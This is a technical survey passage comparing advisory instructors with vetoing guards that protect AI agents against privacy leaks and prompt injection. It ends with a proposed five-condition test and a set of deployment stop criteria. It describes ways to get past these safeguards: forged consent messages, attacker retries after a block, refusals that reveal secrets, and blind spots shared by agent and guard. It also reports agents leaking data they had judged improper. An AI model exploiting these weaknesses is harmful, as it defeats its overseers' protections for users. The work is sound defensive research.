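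The instructor also offers no guarantee. It failed to protect 5.8% of the forbidden items in new scenarios and 20.5% under renewed attack. An item can leak because the note is wrong or because the agent ignores a correct one, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

The obvious next step is to use both, with the instructor advising the agent and the guard checking the draft. Wen and colleagues didn't test this combination either. An item would leak only if both failed. If their mistakes were independent, that would happen for about 1% of items in new scenarios ($0.058\times0.164$) and about 10% under attack ($0.205\times0.497$). The real figures would probably be higher, because a forged message of consent could make both models fail on the same item.

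### The same check in different places

PrivacyChecker, from Wang, Yu and colleagues, gives a clearer view of timing because it uses the same reasoning at several points. A language model lists every flow of information in a task, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and conditions. The model then decides whether each flow is proper and gives a short reason. The final message should omit or generalise anything the model judged improper.

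On the 493 cases of PrivacyLens, this lowered GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. Helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. Having the model state its judgments reduced leaks, especially for weaker models. Qwen3-14B's leak rate was 15.91% when it stated its judgments and 30.63% when it made them silently.

Wang and colleagues then connected an agent running on OpenAI's o3 to working email and note-taking tools. They put PrivacyChecker in three places and ran two sets of tests, one with requests from the agent's own user and one with requests from another agent.

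| Placement | Leak rate, request from the user | Leak rate, request from another agent |
|---|---|---|
| General privacy instruction only | 26.3% | 24.3% |
| In the agent's system prompt | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| In the description of the email tool | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| As a separate check before sending | 5.3% | 8.7% |

The late check did best in one set of tests and worst in the other. With 150 cases, the largest gap between placements comes to about five cases. Timing mattered little here, and much less than whether the agent went through the reasoning at all. (Leak rates were higher on harder tasks with three tools, at 16.7% with PrivacyChecker in the system prompt and 28.6% without it.)

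Microsoft describes the separate check as an "explicit gate". But the agent itself has to call it, so the check is enforced only if the email tool refuses messages without approval.

Binding enforcement could have prevented some of the remaining leaks. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases with PrivacyChecker in its prompt. In 18 of them, it had wrongly judged the flow proper, so a veto based on the same judgment would have allowed the leak too. In 11 others, it had correctly judged the flow improper but shared the information anyway. Separate code that enforced the model's own verdicts would have prevented those 11 leaks and cut the leak rate from 7.3% to about 5%.

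### When a refusal gives something away

Blocking a disclosure doesn't always keep the information private. The simplest failure is a refusal that contains the secret, such as "I can't tell you that Emily's number is ...". *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 attempts to extract a protected value that the model had already received. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of them refusals that quoted it. An agent that follows an instructor's advice to decline a request could still reveal the secret in its refusal, but a guard that checks every outgoing message might catch it.

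A refusal can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. Suppose Mike asks David's agent whether Emily is on medical leave. If the agent answers "no" whenever she isn't and declines to comment whenever she is, Mike can infer from a refusal that she is on leave.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) studied this problem for databases in *Denials leak information*. Suppose a database answers questions about groups but refuses whenever an answer would reveal one person's record. It reports that three employees took 15 days of sick leave in total, and someone then asks for the largest number of days any of them took. If the answer is 5, all three must have taken exactly 5 days, so the database refuses. It would have given any larger number, because that would leave open who took how many days. The refusal therefore reveals all three records.

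Their remedy is to decide whether to refuse using only the questions and the answers already given, not the hidden data. David's agent could likewise decline every question about medical leave, whether or not anyone is on leave. This rule is about possible runs, like the hyperproperty discussed earlier, so a guard that judges each reply separately can't enforce it.

A third problem is that an obvious omission invites questions. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models answer messages on behalf of users with a private detail to hide, then simulated two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions. After the follow-ups, the rate at which an observer could guess the exact detail rose by 8.3 percentage points when the agent had left it out, compared with 6.2 points when the agent had used no protection. The largest rise, 11.8 points, came when the agent had answered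 vaguely.

Leaving the detail out still leaked the least overall for all seven models, because its leakage started much lower. Replacing the detail with a plausible false one had the smallest rise in leakage under questioning, 3.9 points, and kept the reply more useful. But it requires the agent to lie to the recipient, which many users and companies wouldn't accept.

An assistant's helpful requests can also reveal private information. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants arrange services such as hotels and meals for users with a sensitive condition on file. If an assistant asks a work travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes. To measure such leaks, the researchers had a second model read only the assistant's reply and make three guesses at the condition. They then subtracted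 the rate of correct guesses when the assistant had no sensitive record from the rate when it had one.

When given a privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases. But the reader could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively, where a case counts as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the condition away. Wen and colleagues' privacy score counts only the items that the recipient obtains, so it would miss most leaks of this kind. Guidance has an advantage here because it can suggest that the agent ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why.

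Explanations attached to a veto also need care, because they can reveal private information to the agent. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes how information can pass through the refusal itself when a blocked action shapes the agent's later ones. An explanation that names Emily's ID number adds little if the agent already has the number, but it would undo the protection if another defence had kept the number from the agent.

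### Keeping the data from the agent

Several defences keep the secret away from whatever writes the reply. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes one from 2024, AirGapAgent. One language model selects the user data that a task requires, and a second model, which talks to outsiders, receives only that selection. The second model therefore can't reveal any other user data, however persuasive an outsider is, but the selection still depends on the first model's judgment.

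It is difficult for a filter to know what the task requires, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the open problems for such defences. When David tells his agent to book a flight, the filter can work from his instruction before any outsider gets involved. When Mike writes to ask for the meeting time and the ID number, he supplies the task and also the explanation of why he needs both. A filter that relies on his message can be tricked in the same ways as a guard. *Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise points out that filters of this kind weren't designed for an opponent who probes for useful information.

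*Minim* (2026) presents a filter that runs on the user's device and keeps only 12% of the elements in its input. The filter leaked less task-irrelevant information than the general-purpose language models in the comparison, and it kept almost as much of the information the tasks needed.

Other defences edit what the agent has written. Gupta and colleagues tested two of them on an agent with access to a whole team's information. They adapted PrivacyChecker to filter the agent's output and also tried Privasis, a small model that rewrites text to remove private details.

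| Defence | Inappropriate facts passed on | Needed facts passed on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction only | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| With PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| With Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% | 43.1% |

Both filters removed about three quarters of the violations and roughly a fifth of the facts the agent needed. Losing those facts lowered the share of correct decisions with Privasis but not with PrivacyChecker. Privasis lost about as many needed facts when the researchers told it exactly what to remove, so misjudging the norms can't be the main cause of the loss.

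*Capable but Careless* (2026) reports more favourable results. The defences it tests include a separate model that redacts each draft before it is sent and prompts that make the agent consider privacy first. Every defence both reduced leaks and made the agents more useful. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-v4-Pro's leakage fell from 92.4% to 29.1% when it was made to list the recipient and the relevant norms before writing.

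*PriGuardAgent* addresses an earlier step, detecting that an action poses a privacy risk. A planning model chooses among tools that look for personal data, unnecessary data and breaches of regulations, and draws on a memory of past successful analyses. On PrivacyLens, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed risks and false alarms, averaged 0.715. Prompted language models reached 0.629, and the general guard model Qwen3Guard reached 0.162. Such a detector could make a guard more accurate, but its score doesn't show whether the agent can finish the task after a block.

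### What carries over from reinforcement learning

In the lunar landing experiment, a shield that also steered the craft did far better than one that only ruled out wrong moves, because an agent given only a veto doesn't learn what to do instead. The same problem arises in privacy, where an agent under Wen and colleagues' trained guard often withheld the meeting time along with the ID number. Advice is also a reasonable way to encourage the permitted disclosure, since Mike can ask again if David's agent leaves out the time.

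The guarantees proved for such shields don't extend to advice that the agent can ignore. The instructor also relies only on what it learned from 185 failed conversations, without a formal specification or map of states. If each of ten protected items independently had a 94.2% chance of staying private, at least one would leak about 45% of the time, and a leak can't be undone.

The opponent also differs from the one in a safety game, where the environment may choose the worst possible event but can't manipulate the shield's verdict. Mike writes part of the text on which the instructor and the guard base their decisions, so a message he forges in Emily's name can change those decisions. Refusing to answer Mike may also reveal what he wants to know, whereas blocking an unsafe thruster command reveals no secret.

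If a developer can name an item in advance, such as an ID number, ordinary code can keep it out of the agent's context or check the recipient before a message is sent. No argument from Mike will change the result. The instructor is better suited to decisions that nobody can list in advance, such as how to decline politely, which details about the meeting are harmless, and whether to mention that Emily is away.

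## Testing whether advice works without a veto

The instructor that Wen and colleagues trained outperformed their guard, but the two differed in when they acted, whether they could stop the agent and how much information they gave it. A test of whether advice can replace a veto has to vary these three things separately.

### A five-condition test

The test needs a verifier, a component that judges each proposed action and writes advice about it. The test keeps the verifier the same and changes only what happens when it objects.

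| Condition | What happens when the verifier objects |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | The action runs, and the verifier only logs its objection |
| Advice only | The agent gets the advice but may go ahead anyway |
| Veto only | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets a bare refusal |
| Veto with advice | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets the advice |
| Veto with useless advice | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets irrelevant text of the same length |

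The veto is unnecessary only if agents do about as well with advice alone as with both advice and a veto. Agents get the same text in both conditions, so any difference comes from the veto. Comparing a veto alone with a veto plus advice shows what the advice adds. Giving some agents useless advice tests whether the content matters, since any interruption might make an agent reconsider.

The advice has to reach the agent every time. If the agent can choose whether to ask for it, the test also measures how often agents ask.

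Researchers should count violations among the actions that ran, using a check independent of the verifier, because the verifier's own records omit the violations it missed. They should count a task as completed only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. They should count stalls separately, because a low completion score could mean that the agent was repeatedly blocked or that it misunderstood the task. They should also record wrongful blocks, in which the verifier stops a permitted action, and the tokens and time used.

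Blocks are easy to miscount from transcripts alone. In the customer-service tests by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard left a visible error message when it blocked a call, but PolicyGuard removed each blocked call from the transcript, so a count would have found no blocks for PolicyGuard.

### The closest existing test

Zhao and colleagues came closest to this design. They ran four models with no safeguard, with an optional adviser and with the gate described earlier. The adviser is a second copy of the agent's own model, and the agent decides whether to ask it to predict an action's outcome. The gate gets this prediction for every eligible action, including proposals revised after a block.

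The digital workflows came from a benchmark called HarnessAudit, which scores safety and completion out of 100. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits on tools, data or the flow of information. The completion score includes partial credit. The table lists safety first, then completion.

| Model | No safeguard | Optional advice | Gate with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
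| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional advice changed the safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, while the gate raised it for every model, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Differences of two points or less could be chance, since three sets of runs of Qwen3.5-27B without a safeguard scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

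Qwen3.5-27B probably did get worse with optional advice, though. When Zhao and colleagues repeated its tests with two other models as the predictor, its safety score fell by 4.8 points with one and 5.9 with the other.

With the gate, completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and barely changed for the other two models. Compared with no safeguard, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task with the gate and about 2.1 times as many with optional advice. Completion also fell by 6.5 points for GPT-5.6-Terra when it received advice without a gate.

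Results on simulated household tasks were mixed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

| Model | No safeguard | Optional advice | Gate with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate helped Gemini 3.7 Flash a good deal and seems to have hurt GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower with optional advice, but the advice can't have caused the drop because the model never requested any on these tasks. The drop gives a rough idea of how much the household scores can vary by chance, and only the gate's effects on Gemini and GLM are larger.

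A binding gate can still allow an action it has already blocked if the predicted risk falls on a second attempt, as happened in one household run. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the feedback advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the pour. The strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

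### Agents rarely asked for advice

Optional advice may have produced weak results because the agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the adviser in only 25% to 47% of workflow runs, depending on the model, and in at most 16% of household runs. The gate checked every eligible action, so the two conditions differ in how often the agent received a prediction as well as in whether it could ignore one.

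Dividing the change in safety by the consultation rate wouldn't fix this, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly in the hardest cases, or mainly when they had already decided what to do.

Agents consult optional safeguards much more often in some settings than in others. In the electricity-grid experiment described at the start, agents nearly always called the optional checker, and making it mandatory didn't help. An optional safeguard can therefore look useless or sufficient depending on how readily agents use it.

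Asking for advice didn't help much either. After a consultation on a workflow, the agents changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.6-Terra, whose safety score rose most with optional advice, though that 2.6-point rise may well be chance.

In some runs, the agent treated the prediction as permission to act. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for advice before filing it, because a formal filing can't be undone. The predictor forecast no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's check then recorded a breach of an access rule. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes similar problems in agents that can simulate the results of their actions, including hesitation, over-analysis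 and misread predictions.

The predictions were also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that a predictor could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions in the recordings were harmless. Several models missed far more when they had to predict the risk of later actions instead of the current one.

### Deliberately bad advice

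Zhao and colleagues also deliberately damaged the advice, but only with the gate in place. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text, garbled its key words or swapped it for filler of about the same length. In all four, the gate kept its original verdict on each action, so only the text the agent received was worse.

With irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.6 for safety and 71.9 for completion, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with the real feedback. The gate evidently improved safety even without a meaningful explanation. But completion was 10.5 points higher with the real feedback, which suggests that advice attached to a veto helps the agent find another way to finish.

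The other two models in this test also completed less when given irrelevant text. GLM-5.3-Flash became safer, as Qwen had, while Gemini 3.7 Flash became less safe. An agent that gets less done has fewer chances to break a rule, so the gains in safety may partly reflect inactivity.

The fifth version inverted the predictions, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be harmless and allowed those predicted to be risky.

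| Model | Safety with inverted predictions | Completion with inverted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.4 | 19.8 |

These safety scores are higher than those the same models achieved with correct predictions. The inverted gate probably blocked most of the work, since most actions in an office workflow are harmless, and an agent that does almost nothing rarely breaks a rule. A comparison based only on safety scores would therefore have ranked the inverted gate above the working one.

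In a last variation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with better evidence. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and told the agent what happened. Gemini 3.7 Flash's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion rose slightly. The other two models became no safer, and no model avoided all violations over a whole run.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test damaged advice without a gate, so their results can't show whether an agent that is free to ignore advice responds to its content. The results also can't show whether such an agent would follow harmful advice, because the inverted gate would have blocked most other actions.

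### Explaining a block or ending the run

Two other groups compared an informative veto with a harsher one. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied agents under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They trained a small guard model to check each tool call before it runs. The guard outputs a short analysis, classifies whether the user's request is malicious and whether the agent is under attack, and rates the harm of the call.

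In one system, an objection from this guard ended the run. In the other, the agent received the guard's output and could propose a different call. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of user tasks completed, for an agent running on GPT-4o. ASB stands for Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on tool-using agents.

| Test | No safeguard | End the run | Return feedback |
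|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
| ASB, attack in the user's request | 82.3 / 12.5 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 6.8 / 18.9 |
| ASB, attack in a tool's result | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |

Giving the agent feedback instead of ending the run let through slightly more attacks but allowed the agent to complete more tasks, twice as many on AgentDojo. The comparison is imperfect because the system that ended the run also had an extra filter on incoming text. It also doesn't test advice alone. In the example runs that Mou and colleagues published, the flagged call never ran, so both systems used a veto.

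Another of their experiments varied only the guard's message to the agent. With no safeguard, 86.5% of the ASB attacks hidden in tool results succeeded against an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B. The success rate fell to 26.0% when the agent received only the guard's harm rating, and to 7.0% when it received the full analysis. The agent completed 52.5% of tasks with the rating and 58.1% with the analysis.

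A better explanation can reduce successful attacks even when the guard is the same. An agent that doesn't know it is under attack probably keeps trying to carry out the attacker's instructions, and each attempt gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. If the agent learns from the explanation where the instructions came from, it can stop following them.

The feedback also added far less overhead than Zhao and colleagues' gate. It lengthened the agent's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B, partly because the guard sent feedback only when it flagged a problem, about once per task. GPT-4o also needed fewer steps, 3.8 on average instead of 6.4, because it no longer worked on the attacker's task.

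Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a guard that can return a plan to the agent for revision. It labels each proposed action "proceed", "update" or "refuse". "Refuse" is for requests that are harmful in themselves, and "update" is for legitimate tasks contaminated by a malicious instruction. After an "update", the agent receives a structured analysis, revises its plan and submits it for another check. If the plan still fails the check after three updates, the run ends.

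Sun and colleagues trained this guard on examples in which GPT-5.4 had written the analysis. They then compared it with the same model before training, using 2,040 combinations of task and attack from ASB. These percentages are averages over four agents:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, in request / in tool result | User tasks completed, in request / in tool result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 / 69.0 | 15.4 / 41.5 |
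| Untrained | 5.6 / 5.4 | 26.3 / 26.5 |
| Trained | 13.0 / 7.8 | 64.5 / 72.7 |

Training made the guard much more useful but somewhat less safe. The untrained guard tended to refuse any task that contained an attack, while the trained one more often asked for a new plan. Most developers would prefer the trained guard when a successful attack would cause only a small loss. But the trained guard also let in more than twice as many attacks through the user's request, which is a lot to accept for the extra completed tasks if the loss would be irreversible.

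The trained guard also interfered with harmless work. On the ordinary tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, agents refused between 0% and 4% of requests without a safeguard and between 12.5% and 19.3% with the guard. In a separate timing test, the guard increased the average step time from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

When Sun and colleagues ran ToolSafe on three of their agents, few attacks succeeded (3% to 10%), but the agents completed only 1.5% to 16% of the ASB tasks. Mou and colleagues had reported completion rates of 19% to 58% with feedback. Differences in the agents and the scoring may explain part of the gap, since Sun and colleagues allowed five steps and gave no credit for partial completion. ToolSafe also requires agents to write tool calls in a particular text format, and GPT-5.1 failed to do this so often that Sun and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Feedback that helps one agent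 may therefore do little for another.

Neither Mou and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested their advice without a veto, so their experiments don't show whether advice alone would be enough. Both sets of experiments do show that explaining a block works better than ending the run when the agent still has legitimate work to do.

### Why advice did better in the privacy tests

Optional advice had little effect in Zhao and colleagues' tests, while the instructor's notes had a large effect in the privacy tests. Both results can be right because the advice differed in content and in how it reached the agent.

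The agents in the privacy tests couldn't skip the advice because Wen and colleagues' system inserted each of the instructor's notes before the agent drafted a reply. Zhao and colleagues' agents received advice only if they asked for it, which they usually didn't, and when they did ask, they had already prepared an action. The instructor's notes also specified what to share and what to decline, while the predictions in Zhao and colleagues' system described the risk of the agent's own plan. A low predicted risk mostly encouraged the agent to continue.

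Training explains only part of the difference. Wen and colleagues trained the instructor on the agent's responses, while Zhao and colleagues used general models as predictors. But even the untrained instructors beat untrained guards.

The result also depends on which veto the advice is compared with. In the privacy tests, advice outperformed a guard that missed many leaks and returned only a generic error. Zhao and colleagues' gate, by contrast, returned explanations with its objections. Mou and colleagues' experiment with the bare rating suggests how much less effective a veto can be when the agent doesn't learn what was wrong. A more accurate guard that explained its vetoes well would be harder to outperform.

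A developer who wants to drop the veto needs a comparison between specific advice that the agent always receives and the same advice backed by a veto, but this comparison is missing. Anand and colleagues' tests of MENTOR don't provide it either, since they always combined advice with a veto.

### Fifty risky steps

Even very good advice leaves a problem in long tasks, because small risks add up. Suppose an agent faces $n$ steps at which it could break a rule. At each one, it takes a forbidden action with probability $\varepsilon$ despite the advice, and a veto catches a share $c$ of those actions. If the steps are independent, the probability of a run without violations is

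$$P(\text{clean run})=\big(1-\varepsilon(1-c)\big)^n.$$

An agent that follows correct advice 98% of the time has $\varepsilon=0.02$. Over 50 steps, the result depends heavily on the veto:

| Share of remaining errors the veto catches | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| None (advice only) | 36% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a mediocre veto can be worth keeping as a backup to good advice. The agent would have to follow the advice at 99.8% of steps to reach 90% without a veto. If ordinary code can check a rule exactly, $c$ is 1 and the veto blocks every violation of that rule.

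Real errors aren't independent, and in ordinary use this can increase the share of runs without lapses. If an agent's lapses all came from the 2% of runs in which it ignored every piece of advice, 98% of runs would be clean instead of 36%, though the other 2% would go very badly.

An attacker looks for those bad runs and produces more of them. One convincing forged message can make the agent ignore advice at every later step, so the 98% measured in ordinary use no longer applies. The attacker can also try again after a block. If a guard has a 10% chance of missing each new variant, at least one of five variants gets through 41% of the time, and at least one of twenty 88% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

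The calculation also fails if the agent and the guard make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the guard shares. If the guard catches none of those errors and 90% of the rest, it catches 45% overall, and only about 58% of runs stay clean.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found signs of such shared blind spots in agents that operate a desktop computer. They took ordinary tasks that their agent could already complete and added something it had to leave alone. In one task, the agent had to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history without deleting any others. A guard judged each action before it ran. If the guard objected, the agent got an explanation and up to two more tries.

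The best guard classified 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly, but only 50% of those taken from runs of the modified tasks. On the 45 full tasks, it changed very little:

| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped by the guard | – | 2 |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guard on Gemini 3 Pro, so using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues' gate also didn't work better with another company's model. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made the predictions itself, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points when Gemini and DeepSeek models made them.

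A developer therefore can't multiply an adviser's error rate by a guard's and treat the result as the risk of the combined system. The combined system needs its own test, on whole tasks and against attackers who have had time to study the system.

### When to stop a deployment

Testers should write down the limits before such a test starts, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The test also needs enough runs. If 50 independent runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation.

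| What to measure | Which result should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions that ran, in ordinary use | The upper confidence limit is above the rate set in advance |
| The same, under attacks designed for this safeguard | The upper confidence limit is above the rate set for attacks |
| Repeated attempts at a blocked action | One goes through although nothing relevant has changed, as when the gate let the agent pour water beside the live power strip |
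| Tasks completed without a violation | Too few for the system to be useful, however high its safety score |
| Stalling and wrongful blocks | People with permitted requests get stuck and can't reach a human |
| Time and tokens per task | Operators could afford the system only by skipping checks |
| Advice only, compared with veto and advice | Violations rise beyond the limit without the veto, in which case the veto has to stay |
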